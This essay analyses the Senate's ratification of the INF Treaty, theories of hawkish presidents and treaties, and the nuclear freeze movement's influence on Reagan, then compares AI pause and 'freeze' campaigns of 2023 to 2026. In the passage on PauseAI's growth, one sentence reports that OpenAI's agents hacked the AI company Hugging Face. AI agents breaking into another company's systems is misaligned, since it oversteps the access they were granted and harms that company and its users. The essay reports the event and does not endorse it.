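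With 98 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes. Democrats supplied 51, so 15 Republicans were enough, and Reagan got 42. A reluctant Republican had little to gain by voting no, since he would have defied his own president and public opinion without stopping the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP*, Dole's decision to support it left the Anti-Appeasement Alliance "effectively isolated". The treaty was also easier for Republicans to support because the Soviet Union had to destroy more missiles than the United States and admit inspectors, and because the proposal had been a Republican one from the start.

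In return for their help, Democrats attached a condition to the INF Treaty that barred presidents from later reinterpreting it without the Senate's approval. They were responding to the Reagan administration's reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty to make room for SDI. Twenty Republicans voted for the condition.

### The hawk's advantage

Political scientists have a general explanation for why a man with Reagan's record could win such a vote, usually summed up as "only Nixon could go to China." Voters and most legislators know less than the president about whether a rival will keep an agreement. They learn little when a dove supports one, because he would like to cooperate in any case, but a hawk who recommends cooperation probably has a good reason.

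Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, turn this into a formal model of treaty votes. A politician's satisfaction is

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of its resources that his country spends on its military and f is the share that the rival spends. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's relative strength, multiplied by g, which is higher for a hawk. Suppose the country spends 15 percent and the rival 10 percent, and a treaty would lower each by five points. Taking g as 0.4 for a dove and 0.9 for a hawk gives these results:

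| | No treaty | Treaty, both comply | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Hawk | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

A hawkish president would lose by signing an arms treaty that the rival breaks, so when he signs one, a senator can infer that he expects the rival to comply. A dovish president's signature is no evidence of compliance, because he wanted to spend less on arms anyway and is better off with the treaty even if the rival cheats.

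A dovish president can still get a treaty ratified in this model, but he has to make more concessions. He needs the endorsement of a hawkish senator who has seen the same intelligence, and he can get it by offering more military spending on things the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is still informative even though everyone knows about the deal, because the senator would have demanded more to endorse a bad treaty. Kreps and colleagues tested the idea on two pairs of treaties. Nixon had no trouble with SALT I, while Carter came close to trading higher defence spending for SALT II before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan halted ratification. George W. Bush easily won approval for a 2002 agreement with Russia, while Barack Obama had to promise a major nuclear modernisation to win approval for his in 2010.

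Four cases can illustrate the theory but are too few to establish it. Hawkishness is also hard to separate from party loyalty in the model, because a senator who distrusts Moscow behaves the same way as one who wants to deny the president a victory. Either hawkishness or party loyalty could explain the 1988 vote.

Survey experiments avoid part of this problem. Researchers give randomly chosen groups of people the same story about a leader and a rival country, changing only details such as the leader's reputation, so any difference in approval must come from those details. Using such experiments, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) found that hawks were better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation. This is good evidence that reputation matters to voters, but weaker evidence about 1988, because participants did not hear Phillips call the president an idiot and their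 approval does not show how senators would vote. *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks 2022) later argued that a hawk's overtures may be received worse abroad, which could cancel out his advantage at home.

Reagan's first term supports this, since he was just as hawkish from 1981 to 1984 but reached no agreement with three successive Soviet leaders. Goldfien argues that Reagan had lacked a dovish counterpart. Gorbachev did not have to face voters, so his eagerness to compromise did him little political harm at home and made him an attractive partner. He valued Reagan's ability to deliver on an agreement. In July 1986 Nixon urged Gorbachev to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer president, and Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". Goldfien's other case, peace between Egypt and Israel, also paired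 an elected hawk with an unelected dove. Because both cases had this pairing and succeeded, they cannot show how often other pairings would fail.

Reagan also fits the theory less well than he first appears to. It assumes that a hawk dislikes cutting weapons, but Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years. His reputation as a hawk helped him, even though it was misleading on this issue. Phillips and Viguerie had noticed that he was less hawkish about nuclear weapons than his reputation suggested, while most Republican voters had not noticed or did not mind.

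### Party splits in later treaty votes

| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Reagan | 93–5 (1988) | 98% | 91% |
| START I | George H. W. Bush | 93–6 (1992) | 98% | 88% |
| START II | George H. W. Bush | 87–4 (1996) | 100% | 91% |
| Comprehensive test ban | Bill Clinton | 48–51 (1999) | 100% | 7% |
| SORT | George W. Bush | 95–0 (2003) | 100% | 100% |
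| New START | Obama | 71–26 (2010) | 100% | 33% |

The party percentages come from Kreps and colleagues, except those for New START. They report that 90 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans supported New START, which would produce fewer than the 71 votes the treaty received. Every Democrat who voted supported it, as did 13 of 39 Republicans. Kreps and colleagues also misdate the votes on START I and SORT, the 2002 agreement.

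Democrats backed every one of these treaties almost unanimously. Republicans backed the four that Republican presidents signed, including START II, which came to a vote when Clinton was in office, and mostly opposed the two signed by Democrats. After 1984, arms control was not only a Democratic cause, but Republican senators' support depended heavily on which party's president had signed the treaty.

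The test ban is a poor case for judging this because the parties also disagreed about the ban itself. Democrats called for a comprehensive ban in every platform from 1976 to 1988 and Republicans never did, according to an essay published by the Alexander Hamilton Society that compares the parties' platforms since 1948. Ending tests was one of the Freeze campaign's three demands, and it remained a Democratic cause.

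New START is more revealing, since it served much the same purpose as START I, with lower limits and new inspections. Republican support fell from 88 percent for START I to 33 percent for New START eighteen years later. The parties had moved apart on almost everything in that time, so not all of the drop was a reaction to Obama. But SORT, which had no inspection terms of its own, had passed unanimously only seven years before New START. If Republicans had been judging the texts alone, New START should have reassured them more than SORT did.

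Voters had little to do with the Senate's approval of New START. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010 in which most Americans favoured the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. The treaty needed 65 votes and Democrats supplied 58, so Obama needed seven Republicans and got 13. His officials had bargained over nuclear modernisation mainly with Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, who voted no even after securing the spending.

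## Whether the freeze movement changed Reagan's policy

Reagan came into office with officials who talked about winning a nuclear war, but he later signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the freeze movement contributed to this change, partly because they are explaining different things. A movement can change a president's speeches without changing what he offers the other side, and the other side can reject even a better offer. It therefore helps to consider the movement's effects on Reagan's rhetoric, his willingness to negotiate and the INF Treaty separately.

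Wittner, Maar and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf give public pressure much of the credit for the change in Reagan's policy. Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson stress Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons, while Beth Fischer points to a war scare in late 1983. Reagan believed that his military build-up would bring Moscow to negotiate, and others give most of the credit to Gorbachev. More than one of these explanations can be right, but they differ on when we would expect Reagan to have changed course and what we would expect to find in his and his officials' private writings.

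### Public pressure in 1982

If protest moved Reagan, his officials should have worried about it in private, and he should have made concessions when the movement was strongest. His officials were certainly worried. David Gergen, then the White House communications director, recalled that many of his colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's military plans. Wittner takes the remark from Knopf's 1998 book on protest and arms control. On 22 April 1982 Clark, the national security adviser, sent Reagan's three senior aides a memo urging them to go on the offensive before the midterms "rather than waiting and reacting", as Peterson quotes it. Clark also wrote that "the fact that the activists have our attention should be kept secret", according to The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, an article adapted from a 2026 book.

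This is hard to reconcile with former campaigner Howard Lisnoff's claim in CounterPunch that Reagan "completely ignored the Freeze as if it didn't exist". Lisnoff is more convincing about how little the campaign asked of people. He remembers a worker from a nuclear submarine shipyard happily signing his petition, because signing committed the man to nothing.

The timing of Reagan's first conciliatory words also fits the pressure explanation. He told protesters "I'm with you" in an address on 17 April 1982, about five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution and one day after Cavaney advised against deriding the movement. Clark wrote his memo five days after the address, so the memo cannot have prompted it, but the White House was clearly discussing the freeze that week.

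A change in policy is harder to find. Clark wanted to convince Americans that "our policy solutions best meet their desire" for a lower risk of nuclear war, and he meant the policies Reagan already had. In the memos that Maar and Peterson quote, officials argue about whom to meet, what to say and who should coordinate it, but nobody proposes giving up a weapon. Peterson concludes that the White House worked harder to limit the political damage than to reduce the number of warheads.

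The START proposal of May 1982 is a partial exception. Maar notes that the administration had announced the talks the previous autumn but had made no progress by March. Reagan made an offer only when the movement was close to its peak. The movement probably hastened that offer, but it did not get Reagan to propose terms that Moscow was likely to accept.

A better test came that July, a month after the Central Park rally. Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator on intermediate-range missiles, and his Soviet counterpart sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva that would have let some of the missiles stay. A president under heavy pressure to reach an agreement had a good reason to accept it. The White House studied the plan for the rest of the summer and rejected anything short of the zero option. Moscow did not want the compromise either. In March 1983 Reagan did offer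 an interim deal that let each side keep 300 warheads, but Peterson presents this as an effort to reassure NATO allies, who had not taken the zero option seriously.

Reagan's rhetoric also shifted back and forth. Wittner describes a dramatic reversal beginning in April 1982, but by October Reagan was telling veterans that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement. He did not return to a conciliatory tone until January 1984. The part that lasted was his statement in the April address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which he and Gorbachev included in their joint statement at Geneva in 1985.

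### Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons

Lettow and the Andersons think Reagan's policy came from his own wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, an obvious cause that historians looking for outside pressure have missed. If they are right, there should be evidence that he expressed this wish long before the movement existed, that he also did so in private, and that he went further than voters or his advisers were asking.

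There is some evidence that Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Peterson, drawing on Lettow, reports that in 1945 Reagan, then an actor, belonged to a group that wanted international control of atomic energy and the abolition of atomic weapons. In the autumn of 1983, he privately suggested to Shultz that he might propose abolition to Andropov, which horrified Shultz. At Reykjavik he discussed eliminating every nuclear weapon, which the Freeze campaign had been careful not to demand. His claim to the Oklahoma legislature in March 1982 that a freeze did not go far enough is weaker evidence, because it was also a convenient reply to freeze supporters.

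Maar objects that this account leaves out domestic politics, and that Reagan's arms build-up created the movement. He quotes the biographer Lou Cannon's judgement that in nuclear diplomacy Reagan was "content to be a performer rather than a policymaker". That seems fair about 1981, when Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who opposed most arms control, pressed Reagan to adopt the zero option, expecting Moscow to refuse it. It does not fit how Reagan negotiated at Reykjavik.

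A better objection is that Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons since 1945. Because that dislike stayed the same for decades, it cannot by itself explain why he softened his tone in April 1982 or January 1984, but it can explain how he responded to the movement's pressure. A president who was comfortable with nuclear weapons could have responded only by advertising his existing policy better.

Reagan's remark to Shultz shows both motives. He began, "If things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", which is how a politician talks about a problem with voters. But his answer was to abolish nuclear weapons, which was his own idea and not one a pollster would have suggested.

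### *The Day After* and the war scare

On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war and its effects on the people of Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it. The White House prepared as if for a campaign debate. Gergen proposed framing the question as how to prevent a nuclear holocaust, and the answer as supporting Reagan's policies. Officials placed articles in newspapers, and twenty volunteers answered calls from the public. The volunteers were to ask callers whether Reagan was "on the right track in trying to reduce the number of Nuclear Weapons", according to the tally sheet they filled in, which survives as the Reagan Library's *Response to the Movie "The Day After"* (1983).

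Reagan watched a tape of ABC's nuclear war film *The Day After* at Camp David about six weeks before it aired. He wrote in his diary on 10 October 1983 that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Nicholas Meyer, the film's director, later claimed "I changed his mind". The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023), written by the daughter of the ABC executive who conceived the film, traces the INF Treaty back to it. Gizmodo argues instead that Reagan thought the film vindicated his tough policy towards Moscow.

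The diary entry is closer to Gizmodo's reading. Reagan wrote that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", but he already believed in both deterrence and preventing nuclear war before he saw the film. Maar quotes a later diary passage in which Reagan looked forward to Shultz explaining on television that the film showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". The film evidently shook Reagan without changing his policy. But he spoke to Shultz about abolishing nuclear weapons only days after seeing it, so the film may have made an old wish feel more urgent.

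Even if the film influenced Reagan, the Freeze campaign deserves only a small share of the credit. A television executive had the idea for the film. According to The Nation, a Freeze activist ran much of its publicity without ABC's knowledge, but Reagan had seen the tape before most of that publicity reached anyone.

Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) treats the film as one of several frights that autumn. Soviet forces had shot down the Korean airliner in September. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83, and some Soviet officials apparently feared that it was cover for a real attack. In his *Diary Entry* of 18 November (1983), Reagan wrote that the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had briefed him on the plans for fighting a nuclear war. He also wrote that Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack that someone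 ought to tell them no one intended one. Two months later he gave the speech about Ivan and Anya.

Unlike explanations that begin with Gorbachev, this one fits the timing of the January speech, which came fourteen months before he took power. But Able Archer cannot have caused the conversation with Shultz, which took place before the NATO exercise. The main American intelligence assessments of Soviet fears during the exercise date from the spring and summer of 1984, after the speech. Fischer's case is stronger if it rests on the events of the whole autumn rather than on Able Archer alone.

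An election was also ten months away, and a Gallup poll taken as the film came out, cited in the Bulwark article, found that 47 percent of Americans thought the administration had brought the country closer to war. Either fear of war or fear of losing votes would have led Reagan to give a gentler speech in January 1984. The election may explain when he changed his tone, but it doesn't explain why he kept the new tone after winning 49 states, when he could have dropped it if he had only wanted votes. In his January 1985 inaugural address he called for "the total elimination" of nuclear weapons, and he went to Geneva that autumn.

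### How much the public worried

Gallup regularly asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Their answers show how important nuclear war was to them better than their support for a freeze does, because they named the problem unprompted. *The Nation* reports that 24 percent named nuclear war in December 1983, nearly four times the share in July, making it the most common answer. The article attributes the jump to *The Day After*.

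*Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*, the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' official compilation of Gallup's results, has no figure for that December but covers the months on either side. Respondents could name up to three problems.

| Gallup survey | Fear of war, including nuclear war, and international tensions | Other foreign affairs | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
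| October 1982 | 3% | 2% | 61% |
| April 1983 | 11% | 2% | 54% |
| October 1983 | 14% | 7% | 41% |
| February 1984 | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| January 1985 | 27% | not listed | 20% |
| July 1986 | 22% | not listed | 23% |
| April 1987 | 23% | not listed | 13% |
| September 1988 | 5% | 4% | 9% |

If the December figure is comparable with these, the spike was over within about ten weeks. The film may not have caused all of it. Between the October survey and December, a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, the United States invaded Grenada, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks. The claim that nuclear war came first is also doubtful. The share of respondents naming unemployment as the top problem was 41 percent in October and 29 percent in February, so it would have had to fall below 24 percent in between and then recover, unless Gallup was counting the answers differently.

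In October 1982, only 3 percent of Americans named war as a leading problem. That was the lowest figure before 1988 and the most surprising, because it came four months after the largest political demonstration the country had seen and weeks before eight states voted for a freeze. The freeze was therefore a smaller electoral threat that year than the crowds suggested. As unemployment fell, people could give more attention to other issues.

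The jump from 11 to 27 percent in 1984 is probably misleading, because Gallup seems to have merged the two foreign-affairs categories. Together they total 21 percent in October 1983 and 22 percent in February 1984 (a little less if some people named both), not far below the 22 to 27 percent in the next three surveys in the table. Only some of these answers were about nuclear weapons. In January 1986, 30 percent named international tensions of some kind, including 11 percent who meant nuclear war and the arms race, according to the Los Angeles Times news column *The Nation* (1986).

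These numbers partly support the public-pressure explanation. Public worry about war persisted after the campaign faded in the years after 1984, and Reagan had reason to keep it in mind, which is presumably why he thought it would be hard to explain turning down Gorbachev's proposal. But the worry no longer did his party much harm. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that in June 1985 Americans preferred Republicans to Democrats, by 37 to 31 percent, to handle whichever problem they considered most important. The parties had been level on this question throughout 1984.

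### Why Moscow accepted in 1987 what it refused in 1981

Peterson argues that the movement "lost potency" before the 1984 campaign and failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. Wittner concedes that it declined, noting that media coverage fell rapidly after 1983. They disagree about what the movement had already started by then. The White House papers each side has used cannot settle this, because Peterson's are almost all from 1982 and Maar's are from before the 1984 election, and the two governments negotiated the treaty after that.

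Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, and the INF Treaty he signed six years later did that and somewhat more. He ended up roughly where he had begun on these missiles, so historians of the treaty have more to explain about Moscow's change of position than about his.

According to the build-up explanation, Soviet leaders conceded because they faced new American missiles. They did refuse the deal while the missiles were only planned, and they accepted it after the missiles were in place. But they first responded to the deployment by leaving the talks, and neither Andropov nor his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, accepted the zero option. The missiles gave the United States something to trade, but the deal also required a new Soviet leader who wanted it. The missiles' role weakens the case for crediting the treaty to the Freeze campaign, which had opposed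 the deployment. If the campaign had stopped it, Reagan would have had nothing comparable to give up.

Gorbachev made the decisive concessions, first by separating the missiles from SDI and then by giving up the last 100 warheads. Wittner answers that Gorbachev was a "movement convert". He met leaders of Western peace groups, including the Freeze campaign, and told the *Washington Post* in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar organisations. This is some evidence that the movement influenced him, especially on nuclear testing, which he halted unilaterally as activists had urged. But he was speaking to an American newspaper shortly before a summit, and his failing economy could not easily support an arms race. If the peace movement did persuade him, the Freeze campaign was one part of that international movement, and the influence came directly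 to Gorbachev, not through Reagan.

The Nation suggests another route, in which Reagan's gentler tone made it politically easier at home for Gorbachev to pursue agreements. The tone plausibly helped the two men to meet, but it is a less plausible explanation for the final concessions, which Gorbachev made after Reagan had refused to compromise on SDI at Reykjavik.

Public opinion may have had its largest effect on the treaty before the freeze became famous. In 1981 the State Department favoured a more realistic proposal that let each side keep up to 100 launchers. Peterson writes that Reagan preferred zero partly because it was easier to sell to the public, while huge crowds in Western Europe were protesting against the missiles. An offer chosen partly for its public appeal was then difficult to withdraw when Gorbachev accepted it. The credit for that belongs mostly to the European protesters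 rather than to freeze campaigners in the United States.

### An attempt to put numbers on it

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Harrison (2023) estimated the influence of protest in several historical cases to judge whether protests against AI could work. He put that influence at 20 to 40 percent for what he called Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, and at 5 to 15 percent for the treaties that followed.

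Each figure is the probability of the event with the protests minus its probability without them. For example, if Reagan had a 40 percent chance of changing course anyway, Harrison's estimate would mean that the protests raised it to between 60 and 80 percent. He gives only the difference. He ​labels the ranges confidence intervals, but he did not calculate them from data. He judged them after two to four hours of research on each case (two to five, according to his summary).

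The estimates are at least consistent with each other. If protest affected the treaties only by changing Reagan, his change would have raised the chance of the treaties by 25 percentage points on the lower figures (5 divided by 20) and by about 38 on the upper ones (15 divided by 40), and neither effect is absurd.

The history behind Harrison's numbers is shakier. Reagan never moved towards a freeze. Harrison also says Reagan went from accusing the protesters of serving Moscow to saying "I'm with you", but the accusations came six months after the sympathy. His quotation of the remark to Shultz has the same bracketed insertions as Wittner's article, so he may well have relied on Wittner, in which case his estimate doesn't independently support Wittner's argument. Harrison was open about most of this. He warned that he might have misread the cases, asked experts to correct him, and disclosed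 that he had taken part in AI protests. The numbers are a useful record of what one interested person believed after an afternoon's reading, but it would be a mistake to treat them as measurements in further calculations. Harrison was right to rate the movement's effect on the treaties well below its effect on Reagan.

### What the movement can take credit for

The evidence is strongest for the movement's effect on Reagan's rhetoric. Officials discussed how to answer the movement, Reagan spoke to its supporters directly, and his language moved closer to theirs, although it turned hostile for a time in the autumn of 1982. His own beliefs made the change easier and probably explain why it lasted.

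The movement sped up Reagan's 1982 START proposal, but the proposal led to no agreement while he was president. Talks on intermediate-range missiles had opened in November 1981, too early for the American campaign to have influenced them much. By the time they resumed in 1985, the campaign had lost the 1984 election, but the public still worried about war and Reagan had promised to do something about it.

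Little evidence supports the claim that the freeze movement caused the INF Treaty. The movement may have made the treaty somewhat more likely, by making Reagan more popular when he was conciliatory than when he was belligerent, and by adding American voices to those Gorbachev heard. But the treaty's terms dated from 1981, the missiles the United States traded away came from a deployment the campaign had fought, and the Soviet Union made the concessions.

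Reagan also granted none of the campaign's three demands. The United States kept producing and deploying new weapons throughout his presidency, and it kept testing them even while the Soviet Union had stopped testing. American tests ended only in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium, co-sponsored by Mark Hatfield, on a reluctant George H. W. Bush.

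## AI pause campaigns from the 2023 letter to the freeze campaigns of 2026

In 2026 several groups that want to stop the development of more powerful AI adopted the language of the nuclear freeze movement. They tend to credit that movement with more than the evidence supports, but they have copied its best idea, a single demand that anyone can understand. The first well-known request for an AI pause was addressed to companies rather than voters, and the demand changed several times before campaigners began calling it a freeze.

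### Four open letters

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. One was Elon Musk, who soon founded an AI company. No leading laboratory paused. Any that did would have fallen behind competitors that kept going, and nobody had a good way to check whether the others had stopped.

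The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did sign a different statement that year, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was easier to sign because it did not ask them to do anything. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, explains that the centre meant the statement to establish a consensus about the risks, whereas the institute's letter called for a specific policy by a specific time.

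The institute's next major demand, in October 2025, was a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition would apply to every developer, though only governments could enforce it. It was stricter than the 2023 letter because it had no time limit, and looser because companies could keep training better models that fell short of superintelligence. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described the target as research that could lead to superintelligence, a broader category that would include much ordinary AI research.

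The signers in 2025 came from both parties. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) lists Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety, an ally of the institute, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and that description seems right.

In March 2026, organisations joined individuals in signing a declaration of 34 principles that the institute helped coordinate. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the progressive group Public Citizen, as well as Bannon, Beck and the Congress of Christian Leaders. AIChief's *AI's Political Resistance Rises* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, describes a private meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, where about 90 people from a similar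 range of groups discussed AI. They did not know who else was coming until they entered the room.

The declaration's demands included a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, compulsory labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. None of these would stop a company from training a larger model. A broad coalition is easier to assemble around 34 principles than around one, because each group can sign for the principles it cares about. The teachers' union and Bannon agreed that people should stay in charge of AI, but they might not agree to pause it. The institute's $8 million advertising campaign that spring was similarly cautious. It ran in five states with Senate elections in 2026, and one of its slogans was "Protect what's human, regulate AI".

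In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means using AI to build better AI. Nobody would have had to slow down until those tools existed. The quotation comes from the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, which puts the number of signers in the thousands, though that may be too high.

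The employees asked for less than the institute had in 2023, but their signatures may be more persuasive. Their salaries and shares depend on AI, so they are unlikely supporters of a slower pace, much as hawks are unlikely supporters of an arms treaty. A sceptic could answer that rules on pacing might protect the leading companies from newer rivals.

### The protest groups

The protesters have generally asked for more than the letters did. PauseAI, which began in 2023, wants governments to agree on a worldwide pause. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, called for "a global treaty that pauses this race, until we know how to retain control", according to Built In's *Anti-AI Explained*. PauseAI does not consider itself anti-AI. When Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* appeared under a title that used that label, PauseAI asked for a correction and described itself as a group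 for AI regulation and safety.

Some activists found PauseAI too mild. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and found that they both favoured civil resistance, which the group does not allow (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). Reichstadter then helped found Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of work. In September 2025 he spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, but the company did not respond.

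Reichstadter had earlier gone on hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Opponents of a pause could use this record against it, much as opponents of the nuclear freeze could have used Randy Kehler's imprisonment for draft resistance. But Kehler ran the main freeze organisation, while Reichstadter belonged to a small group that had left the larger one.

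Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, held a parallel hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He later founded Stop the AI Race, which asks the United States and China to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. On 14 November 2026, five days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, about 150 people demonstrated for such a treaty outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to an AFP report carried by the news site enikos.gr in *«Stop The AI Race»*, the group had announced rallies in about 20 cities worldwide.

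One protester, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, said the group wants a treaty because OpenAI would get ahead if only Anthropic slowed down, and China would get ahead if only the United States did. Forsberg had a similar reason for making her freeze bilateral.

### "Freeze AI Now"

Irreplaceable, a group launched on 28 August 2026, has borrowed most openly from the nuclear freeze. On 20 October it organised a national student walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* told students that a million people had filled Central Park in 1982 and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink", adding, "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn."

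The 1982 rally took place on a Saturday, so almost nobody walked out of work or school to attend. The larger problem is the suggestion that the rally made the American and Soviet governments step back. Four months later, Reagan was accusing the movement of serving Moscow's ends, and the INF Treaty was still more than five years away.

The organisers wanted a halt to new AI development until the public had more say in how companies use the technology, a share of the economic benefits and stronger protection against catastrophic risks, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. These conditions match the group's aims of "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", but they are vague. An inspector could in principle have reported that both superpowers had stopped producing missiles, but it is unclear who would decide that the public had enough say for AI companies to resume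 development.

Local organisers used the day for various causes. At Florida A&M University they focused on surveillance, and at the Colorado School of Mines on the environment and jobs. A teachers' union leader at the Massachusetts State House called for "Schools, not screens", as Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reported. In downtown Denver the rally's organiser asked for a freeze on AI and "a statewide moratorium", and spoke about keeping data centres out of Colorado communities, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. FOX 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* described the demand as a freeze on data centres, although the organisers' stated demand was about AI development. The 1982 rally also joined the freeze to other causes, with its call to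 "Fund Human Needs", but its marchers agreed on what they wanted to freeze.

On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable's education fund sued in San Francisco to freeze AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The freeze would last until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* (2026).

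In the suit, the groups allege that the companies have broken a California law against unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. Plaintiffs generally have to show that they were injured themselves, and the groups say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the harms. One political advantage of the lawsuit is that a judge can grant an injunction without a majority in Congress. However, a halt on all new models would be a sweeping response to past cyberattacks, and an order would not bind any developer outside the five companies.

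### Which demands amount to a freeze?

Forsberg's freeze was bilateral and covered every new nuclear weapon. The table compares the AI demands that would actually stop someone from building something.

| Campaign | Who would have to stop | What they would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | All AI laboratories | Training models beyond GPT-4 | At least six months have passed |
| 2025 statement | All developers | Building superintelligence | Scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
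| PauseAI | All countries, by treaty | Building more capable AI | People know how to keep control of it |
| Stop the AI Race | The United States and China, by treaty | Building superintelligence | The treaty ends |
| Freeze AI Now | Developers under American law | New AI development | The public has a say, a stake and protection |
| November lawsuit | Five American companies | Developing or deploying new models | Safeguards and accountability are in place |

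The two campaigns that use the word "freeze" most prominently resemble the nuclear freeze less than some of the others do. Irreplaceable aims for federal legislation, and the lawsuit names only American companies, so both would restrain only the United States. Stop the AI Race's proposal is bilateral, as the nuclear freeze was, but it would let both countries improve their models until they came close to superintelligence. PauseAI's proposal is closest to Forsberg's because it would have everyone stop where they are under an international agreement.

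This could matter a great deal politically. When opponents called the nuclear freeze unilateral, its supporters could correctly reply that its terms were bilateral, but supporters of an American freeze on AI cannot say the same. Many of the people involved presumably want a treaty as well, since Stop the AI Race is one of the walkout's partners, but a voter who hears only "Freeze AI Now" would not know that.

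### How large the protests are

The AI protests are tiny compared with the 1982 rally in Central Park. The lower estimate for that rally, 750,000, is 5,000 times the crowd outside OpenAI. Irreplaceable has not had a protest close to that size either. WTXL reported that organisers expected walkouts at more than 50 places. At one of them, the State University of New York's Purchase campus, "dozens" of students took part, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026). Even 1,000 people at each of 50 sites would have totalled 50,000, a fifteenth of the lower estimate for 1982.

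PauseAI has grown quickly from a low base. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI had groups in 17 countries by the autumn of 2026. Weekly volunteer sign-ups worldwide doubled to about 100 after news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone. These sign-ups came in response to particular news stories, so it is too early to say whether the volunteers will stay.

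The Freeze campaign also started small, but it held its great rally only 26 months after the Call. AI pause campaigns had held no comparable rally by November 2026, 44 months after the letter calling for a six-month pause. The nuclear campaigners could draw on peace groups and churches that had organised against nuclear weapons for decades. But the crowds of 1982 made the freeze seem more important to voters than it was, and an AI pause could matter more to voters even with much smaller rallies.

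### Has the pause already become a cause of the left?

Well-known conservatives, including Bannon and Beck, signed the declaration in March, but there were none among the 18 partners that Irreplaceable listed for the October walkout. The partners included the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement (a climate group), National Nurses United, Schools Drop ICE and Public Citizen, which had also signed the declaration. Many of the 18 are progressive organisations. The two senators quoted on the walkout's web page were Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Irreplaceable also collects donations through ActBlue, the platform that Democratic candidates use.

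None of this proves that conservatives dislike the idea of a freeze. Signing a statement takes less effort than organising students, and progressive groups already had the campus networks. But a Republican student who looked up the walkout would have found few supporters from his own side. A campaign's supporters can thus give partisans a cue before any president has taken a position.

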